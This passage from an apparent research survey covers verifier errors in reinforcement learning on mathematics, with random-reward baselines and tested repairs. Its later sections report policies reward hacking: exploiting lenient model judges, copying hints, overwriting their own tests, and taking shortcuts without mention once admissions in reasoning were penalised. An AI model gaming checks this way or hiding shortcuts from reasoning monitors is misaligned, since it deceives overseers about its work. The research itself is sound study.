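The damage is 1.75 when 14 of 16 responses are correct, 4 when 8 are correct, and 1.75 again when only 2 are correct, so a weak model can have as little damage as a strong one. The damage equals the total advantage that true rewards would have given the correct responses, so random rewards give them none on average. Low damage therefore means there was little advantage to lose, which may explain why a strong model's scores stay steady but not why they rise.

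In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) separate the effect of the starting model from the effect of the quality of the responses it trains on. They took two versions of OLMo-2-7B, one from the end of its main training and one from slightly later, during a stage with more carefully chosen data. They saved a set of responses from one version, assigned random rewards, and trained both versions on the same material. They then tested both on newly generated word problems, which the models could not have memorised. Each row summarises 16 runs.

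| Source of responses | Version trained | Accuracy before | Best run | Average gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier version | Earlier | 2.5% | 9.5% | 0.6 |
| Earlier version | Later | 13.5% | 80.0% | 4.5 |
| Later version | Earlier | 2.5% | 14.0% | 2.9 |
| Later version | Later | 13.5% | 57.0% | 13.7 |

The later version gained more from both sets of responses, so the difference can't come from the share of correct responses that happened to earn a reward. However, the best runs are misleading about what random rewards usually do. In the second row, one run gained 66.5 points. The 16 runs gained 4.5 points on average, or 72 in total, so the other 15 averaged less than half a point. Picking out the best run also requires the answer key, which random rewards were supposed to make unnecessary.

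In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced each training question with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and put the answer on a marked line. In the best of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. When they also removed the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The model had no problems to practise on in either case, so the gain probably came from learning to respond more consistently to the instruction. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism could be this superficial.

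True rewards can raise scores far more than random ones. When trained on fresh responses at each step, the earlier version of OLMo-2 gained 79.5 points on average from true rewards and 4.3 from random ones. Random rewards can also sharply reduce accuracy. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, gave random rewards to an instruction-trained OLMo 3 model on 100 mathematics prompts. Its accuracy on the school word problems in GSM8K fell from 86% to about 32%, while its scores on general knowledge and instruction following fell by only two or three points.

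Clay and colleagues explain that training on a narrow set of prompts makes a model more committed to its likely responses, which helps if those responses are right. This fits Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improved with 100 mathematics prompts but not with 10,000 general ones. It fits OLMo 3 less well, since a model that starts at 86% should benefit from committing to its likely answers. The OLMo 3 result also counts against the idea that strong models gain most. A large gain from random rewards seems to require existing ability, but no one can yet reliably predict which models will improve.

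### Baselines for a new reward

On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a new reward that adds 20 points to MATH-500 has done no better than random rewards. To show that a reward teaches reasoning, a developer should therefore repeat the training with random rewards and with a format reward. The format baseline matters for other model families too, because in Xin and colleagues' Llama model the format reward's gain was more than half as large as the correctness reward's. The developer should run the random-reward training several times, since one lucky run can account for nearly all of the average gain.

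The untrained model should be evaluated with the best available prompt and the same token limit and answer extractor as the trained one. Evaluating it this way takes much less compute than another training run, and it may remove most of the apparent gain.

The test problems should be newer than the model's training data or be generated by a program. A recent competition is useful but small. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so a developer who relies on the AIME needs many attempts per problem and preferably several years' papers. A program can generate thousands of new arithmetic problems, but these cover only a small part of mathematics, so it is best to use both kinds of problem.

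Finally, the comparison should include at least one model from outside the Qwen family, which dominates this research. With a model such as OLMo, whose training data is public, researchers can also search the data for the test problems instead of inferring what the model has seen from how it completes half-finished questions.

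## Which repairs have been tested?

Researchers have tried replacing the verifier, adjusting the training update to account for the verifier's errors, searching for bugs in the verifier before training, and checking some accepted answers by other means. They have usually tested each repair against only one kind of error, but a repair that restores rewards for correct answers can also cause the verifier to accept wrong ones.

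### Asking a model about the rejections

Rule-based checkers for mathematics mostly fail by rejecting correct answers, so the most common repair is to have a language model check the rejected answers again, as Xu and colleagues do with TinyV. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) measured how much reward is lost through these wrong rejections. They collected 8,000 responses to problems from four mathematics data sets and had GPT-4o judge whether each answer matched the reference. GPT-4o's judgements agreed closely with those of two human annotators.

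The table gives each checker's *recall* (the percentage of correct responses it accepts) on responses from a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. *Precision* (the percentage of accepted responses that are correct) was 98% or higher in every case.

| Checker | MATH | DeepScaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl, mainly string matching | 92 | 86 | 89 | 78 | 35 |
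| Qwen-Math | 95 | 94 | 94 | 86 | 58 |
| Math-Verify | 95 | 94 | 95 | 88 | 47 |

Huang and colleagues emphasise an average recall of 86%, which is the string matcher's average on the four mathematics sets. The other two checkers average 92% and 93%, so a developer who relies on string matching could recover about half of the missing rewards by switching to better rules. The remaining failures are harder to fix with rules. In one, the reference was π/4 and the response was 45°, which a checker can match only if it takes into account that the question is about angles. Recall was lower on responses from stronger models, probably because they solve harder problems, whose answers are harder to compare.

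Huang and colleagues built a hybrid verifier in which the rule-based Math-Verify checks every response and a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model rechecks the ones it rejects. On the fixed set of responses, adding the model raised recall by about three points and lowered precision slightly, to between 95% and 99%. They then trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on DeepScaleR. The average score on six mathematics tests was 55.0 with the rules alone and 57.3 with the hybrid, which took 25.7% more training time. Training for longer with the rules alone did not close the gap.

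A hybrid verifier that runs the rules first still has nearly all of the model's false positives, because every wrong answer the rules reject goes on to the model. Gupta and Joshi cite measurements on MATH-500 by Cai and colleagues, in which a rule checker rejected 10.4% of correct responses and accepted no wrong ones, while a model verifier accepted 33.6% of wrong ones. The rules alone have a J of about 0.90. If that model judged the answers the rules rejected, J could not exceed 1 − 0.336, or about 0.66, even if the model recovered every correct response. Developers should therefore measure the model's false positives on wrong answers that the rules have already rejected.

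### A better judge that made training worse

Huang and colleagues next tried to improve the judge in their hybrid by fine-tuning the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on about 20,000 of its own judgements that agreed with GPT-4o's. On responses that the rules had rejected, its average precision rose from 68% to 73% and its recall from 49% to 62%.

The fine-tuned judge did worse in training. To detect reward hacking, the researchers sampled responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint and compared the verifier's rewards with GPT-4o's. After about 450 steps on DeepScaleR, the fine-tuned judge's rewards jumped while GPT-4o's did not, and GPT-4o's then fell steeply. The rewards diverged in the same way near step 400 on Skywork-OR1 and near step 200 on the science questions.

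The next table compares the rules alone with two hybrids, one using the fine-tuned judge and the other using general-verifier, a model of the same size that other researchers trained to check answers. The first two rows are averages over the six mathematics tests, and the third is accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions.

| Training data | Before training | Rules alone | With general-verifier | With fine-tuned judge |
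|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 41.0 | 55.0 | 57.0 | 55.6 |
| Skywork-OR1 | 41.0 | 58.7 | 60.6 | 55.5 |
| General science | 36.4 | 41.4 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

The mathematics scores come from each run's best checkpoint, so they omit much of the damage. On DeepScaleR, the fine-tuned judge seems slightly better than the rules, but the run that used it later collapsed. On the science questions, the policy ended up slightly worse than before training.

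Some model judges can accept trivial text that contains no answer, including some that no policy exploited in these experiments. Huang and colleagues suggest that their policies were too weak to find every flaw. If so, a stronger policy may exploit a judge that was not exploited in an earlier training run.

They recommend *discriminative* verifiers, which return a verdict directly, over *generative* ones, which write out their reasoning first. They argue that a misleading response can steer the reasoning and therefore the verdict. In a DeepScaleR run with a discriminative verifier called xVerify-3B, the rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's throughout, and the policy's AIME score reached 21.7, compared with 20.4 for the original hybrid. This is encouraging but doesn't cleanly test the explanation, because xVerify-3B is also twice the size of the judge that failed and was trained differently.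 In addition, general-verifier writes out its reasoning and was not hacked either.

A verifier's accuracy on fixed responses is a poor guide to how much it improves training. Gupta and Joshi report that xVerify judged fixed responses far more accurately than Math-Verify but improved the trained policy by only 0.8 points. They also note that policies learn to box their answers to satisfy Math-Verify. This is probably part of why the gain was small, because a policy that has learned the accepted format no longer produces many of the responses that Math-Verify misjudges.

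Inaccurate judges can make a policy worse even if it finds no exploit. In one comparison that Gupta and Joshi cite, judges that were at most 81% accurate left the policy worse than it started, while those that were at least 92% accurate improved it.

A developer can also retrain a judge on the texts that have fooled it. In experiments by Li, Wu and Liu that Gupta and Joshi describe, this cut the average number of false positives during a GRPO run from 655 to 42 and eliminated the eight collapses that had occurred with the original judge. But a new search found other texts that fooled the retrained judges between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

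### Answers that rules can hardly read

Model verifiers are most useful for answers such as matrices, sets and piecewise functions. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) built a training set of 248,000 graduate-level problems with such answers and found Math-Verify "surprisingly fragile" on them.

One comparison of verifiers used 168 cases in which Math-Verify and OpenAI's o3 disagreed about whether two answers were equivalent. People labelled the cases and found that o3 was right in 158 of them (94.05%), so Math-Verify's rules were at fault in nearly all of these disagreements. The figure doesn't measure o3's overall accuracy, because the comparison leaves out every case where the two verifiers agreed, including any where both were wrong.

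Aggarwal and colleagues got their best results by training with GPT-OSS-120B, a 120-billion-parameter model, as the verifier. Across four policies, training on their problems raised scores on their own benchmark by 7.22 to 18.35 points. A different model, o3, graded the benchmark, so weaknesses specific to the training verifier are less likely to have inflated the scores. A verifier of this size needs a lot of compute, which is much harder to justify for problems with whole-number answers, where rules already do well.

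### Correcting the update for known error rates

Another approach keeps the faulty verifier and adjusts the training signal. A *backward correction* reverses the average distortion that random errors cause:

corrected reward = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

With a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 20%, an accepted response gets a reward of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7, or about −0.14. The average reward is then 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one, the same as with a perfect verifier.

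The correction requires both error rates, and it becomes noisy when J is small. If the false positive rate is 50% and the false negative rate is 40%, J is 0.1, so an accepted response gets +5 and a rejected one gets −5. The reward still averages 1 for correct responses and 0 for incorrect ones, but each reward is a very poor guide to whether the response was right.

A *forward correction* needs only the false-negative rate (FNR). One version gives each accepted response a weight of FNR and each rejected response a weight of −(1 − FNR). In the first example, these are +0.2 and −0.8. A correct response then averages 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, while a wrong one averages 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, the update therefore directly lowers only the probability of wrong responses, which makes correct ones more likely because the probabilities must add up to 1. The false-positive rate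 changes the size of the update, but not its direction unless J is negative.

Cai and colleagues tested both corrections. Gupta and Joshi report that the team estimated the false-negative rate during training by sending about 10% of the answers that the rules rejected to a small model. When the team added false negatives that depended on the answer's format, the forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2. With real verifiers, the corrections gained 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

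*Noise-corrected GRPO* (2025), by El Mansouri and colleagues, tested a related correction. They converted the scores of learned reward models into right-or-wrong verdicts and estimated one false-positive rate and one false-negative rate from a small labelled set. Gains on mathematics were as large as 6.7 points. But a single pair of rates can fit badly. If a checker rejects half of all correct answers that are sets but almost none that are whole numbers, the average false-negative rate is wrong for both. *Noise-corrected GRPO* leaves rates that vary by problem to future work.

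Both methods apply the correction after GRPO normalises the rewards. The backward correction shifts and scales every reward in a group by the same amounts, so if it came first, subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation would undo it.

Even after normalisation, using the same rates for every problem changes the average size of the updates but not their average direction. This version of the correction should therefore help most when size matters, such as when training has a fixed length or a penalty for drifting from the starting model, both of which were true of El Mansouri and colleagues' runs.

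Neither method repairs wrong reference answers. Zhu and Kang found that the forward correction failed on references that matched the model's own mistakes, even when it used the true error rates. J is zero or negative for a problem with a wrong reference, but this can't be seen in an average over the whole data set. Only rechecking the references worked. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either method against false positives that a policy can learn to trigger. These would be difficult to correct for because the error rate rises as the policy learns to trigger them, so an estimate from the start of training soon becomes too low.

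### Searching for bugs before training

Since a rule-based verifier is ordinary software, a developer can test it before training starts. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) adapts *fuzzing*, which finds bugs by feeding a program many awkward inputs. Its fuzzer makes variants of responses to simple arithmetic problems, such as ones with contradictory answers, missing markers or equivalent fractions, and labels each variant right or wrong. It then gives them to two verifiers, one permissive and one strict. A developer can inspect the responses that only the permissive verifier accepts, which are possible exploits, and add a check.

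Each test run had 120 wrong mathematical responses. A deliberately faulty checker, which treated the first number anywhere in a response as its answer, accepted about 83% of them. Ray then added one check at a time.

| Checks in place | Wrong responses accepted, out of 120 |
|---|---|
| First number anywhere | 100 |
| + a marked final answer | 28 |
| + rejection of contradictory final answers | 28 |
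| + a tight numerical tolerance | 0 |

Ray wrote both the strict checks and the faults they were meant to catch, so the zero is less impressive than it looks. The step-by-step results are more useful because they show which check removed most of the errors and that the contradiction test added nothing on these cases.

Ray also tested real libraries. Math-Verify accepted 10 of 60 responses labelled wrong and all 40 labelled right. In all ten false positives, the right value appeared in the text but not as a marked final answer. Whether these are errors depends on what the developer wants. A response that ends with "it comes to 12" has arguably answered the question, but one that only mentions 12 along the way has not.

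A stricter checker built on SymPy, an algebra library, accepted all 40 correct responses and none of the 60 wrong ones. Its strictness therefore didn't cause it to reject any correct answers in this test, although Ray presents it as an example of the drawback of strictness because it could read only 76 of the 100 responses, compared with 90 for Math-Verify. It would probably reject some correct answers in a more varied set, like the one in Xin's audit.

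Fuzzing needs little computing power. Ray ran the experiments in plain Python on a local computer without a graphics processor. A simple learning program that chose among fixed response templates earned an average reward of 0.972 from a faulty mathematics checker, although the strict checker accepted only 16.9% of its choices. This shows that a program can find a planted bug with little feedback, but Ray did not train a language model, so the experiments do not measure how much fuzzing improves a trained policy.

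Testing the verifier on the policy's own responses may also help, since an artificial set can miss errors the policy makes often. Gupta and Joshi describe an audit that used 16 samples per problem to predict where programming tests would reward wrong code during training. Repairing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the reward for wrong code. The faulty tests had not lowered accuracy on new problems, so the main benefit in that case was a reward curve that reflected correctness more accurately.

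### Auditing some of the accepted answers

Fuzzing cannot find every bug, so Moya and colleagues study what a developer can do during training about errors the verifier accepts. They prove that no method relying only on the verifier's verdicts is guaranteed to make these errors rarer without also making correct responses rarer.

To see the idea behind the proof, suppose a verifier accepts two methods for simplifying 16/64: dividing the numerator and denominator by 16, and striking out the sixes. The verdicts don't show which method is sound, so an automatic rule that uses them to suppress the second method would also suppress it if it were the sound one. The result also covers penalties for drifting from the starting model, which may still reduce hacking in practice but cannot be guaranteed to leave correct responses unharmed.

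The extra information has to come from *audits*, which reveal whether particular accepted responses are correct. A simple use of audits would be to make the audited errors less likely, but this can suppress correct responses that resemble them. Moya and colleagues propose a *projected audit correction*:

update = g − λh⊥

Here g is the change to the model's weights that raises the acceptance rate fastest, and h is the change that most increases the audited errors. The method removes the part of h that points along g, leaving h⊥, which is at right angles to g. The number λ sets the strength of the correction.

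A correction at right angles to g doesn't change how fast the acceptance rate grows, at least for very small steps. If the verifier accepts every correct response, the acceptance rate is the share of correct responses plus the share of accepted errors. So if the correction lowers the share of accepted errors, it raises the share of correct responses by the same amount. The argument fails if the verifier also rejects some correct responses, which is a serious restriction for ordinary mathematics checkers.

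In the language-model test, a small model had to replace every digit in a sequence according to given rules, but the verifier checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint in which only the last two digits were correct, so the model could earn the reward by copying the hint. Moya and colleagues trained the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected responses, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO.

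| Training | Correct responses on new prompts |
|---|---|
| GRPO alone | 2.2% |
| With audits of all accepted responses | 97.2% |
| With audits of a quarter of accepted responses | 95.2% |

The small difference between the last two rows suggests that a developer need not audit every accepted response, but this task was unusually easy to audit. It had one planted trick, so a modest sample could represent the whole problem, and a program could supply the true labels automatically. A real run might have dozens of rare errors that each take an expert several minutes to check. Auditing a quarter of accepted responses is also a lot of work when the verifier accepts nearly all of them, as it did under GRPO alone (99.4%).

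### Learning only from rejections

Some verifiers can spot certain mistakes but cannot confirm that an answer is right. A checker for a logic grid, for instance, might test whether each entry is an allowed value without knowing the solution. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (Xu, He and colleagues, 2026) measured such a checker on a 4-billion-parameter model's responses to Zebra puzzles. Every response it rejected was wrong, but so were 73% of the responses it accepted.

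Their method, NOPO, never rewards an accepted response directly. It makes rejected responses less likely, with two limits on how hard it pushes. The first depends on how far the response's probability p has already fallen from its value p₀ in a reference copy of the model:

strength = 2 / (1 + (p₀/p)^β)

If β is 1, the strength is 1 at the starting probability, 0.67 when the probability has halved, and 0.18 when it has fallen to a tenth. This decline stops the policy from moving further and further away from old mistakes.

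The second limit is the share of the group that the verifier accepted. If it accepted 4 of 16 rollouts, NOPO multiplies the push by 1/4, and if it accepted none, NOPO makes no update. Rejections indicate what to avoid but not what to do instead, so pushing hard when every attempt has failed could produce new kinds of failure.

The next table gives the percentage of problems that the models solved at least once in 16 attempts. On OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, the language model looked for errors in its own solutions.

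| Test and model size | Before training | GRPO | NOPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra puzzles, 4 billion | 71.3 | 74.4 | 79.4 |
| Zebra puzzles, 8 billion | 56.3 | 60.6 | 66.3 |
| OlympiadBench, 4 billion | 73.8 | 74.4 | 75.3 |
| OlympiadBench, 8 billion | 74.4 | 77.0 | 76.5 |

NOPO did clearly better on the puzzles but made little difference on OlympiadBench. The models flagged only about a tenth of their own wrong solutions there, so NOPO had few rejections to train on.

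Counting a problem as solved if any of 16 attempts succeeds favours policies that try varied approaches. With one attempt per problem on CodeContests, a set of programming problems, the model trained with GRPO solved 37.2%, the one trained with NOPO 26.9% and the untrained model 25.0%. With 512 attempts, the NOPO model solved 67.0%, the untrained model 51.1% and the GRPO model 48.5%. NOPO is therefore promising for systems that generate many candidates and can choose among them. GRPO was much better in this test for a model that gives one answer, even though about a fifth of the responses that the verifier accepted before training were wrong.

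NOPO, which learns only from rejections, would also be a poor match for an ordinary mathematics checker. Such a checker errs mostly by rejecting correct answers, so NOPO would discard the more reliable signal, its acceptances.

### Penalising what the reasoning says

One repair is to penalise a policy for writing in its reasoning that it is taking a shortcut. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run that did this by accident, by applying a penalty for taking shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

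The penalty has the same weakness as a format reward, because it depends on what the text looks like. A policy can avoid it by solving the problem properly or by leaving out the admission, and leaving it out is often easier. Omitting the admission also makes the remaining shortcuts harder to find, because developers who read the reasoning to choose which answers to audit would lose one of their best clues.

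Another method detects the shortcut from the model's internal activity. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Wu and Tang on programming tasks in which the policy could overwrite its own tests. Wu and Tang found a pattern of activity that accompanied this shortcut and reduced the advantage of rollouts that showed it strongly. The share of rollouts that hacked the tests fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of problems solved rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. This is a large improvement on a very bad run, but hacking remained common and the method covers only one exploit. With longer training, a policy might also learn to take the shortcut without showing the pattern.

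### Matching the repair to the error

Gupta and Joshi found only seven studies that tested a defence against exploitable false positives during reinforcement learning, each on one task or a few models. They found no repair shown to work against random, systematic and exploitable errors together. The table also includes four narrower repairs: rechecking references, renaming the objects in a puzzle, using a true verifier on some steps, and giving bonuses only for right answers.

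| Repair | Kind of error in the test | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model checks the rules' rejections | False negatives | Can add false positives |
| Discriminative model as the second verifier | False negatives, with a watch for hacking | One run, with no comparison that isolates the design |
| Retraining a judge on texts that fooled it | Exploitable false positives | New texts still fool it |
| Correction for known error rates | Random errors and format-dependent false negatives | Fails on wrong references, untested on exploitable errors |
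| Checking references again | Wrong references | Fixes only the references that someone checks |
| Fuzzing before training | Planted bugs and permissive extraction | No language model trained |
| Projected audit correction | One planted, exploitable false positive | Needs true labels and assumes no false negatives |
| Learning only from rejections | False positives from incomplete checks | Much weaker than GRPO on a single attempt |
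| Renaming objects | Lists of examples in place of a rule | Catches only shortcuts that depend on names |
| True verifier on some steps | Planted systematic errors | Preventing collapse took every second step |
| Bonuses only for right answers | Bonuses earned by wrong answers | No signal when every answer is wrong |
| Penalty on written reasoning | Openly discussed shortcuts | More shortcuts went unmentioned |
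| Penalty on internal activity | Overwriting the tests | One exploit, which did not disappear |
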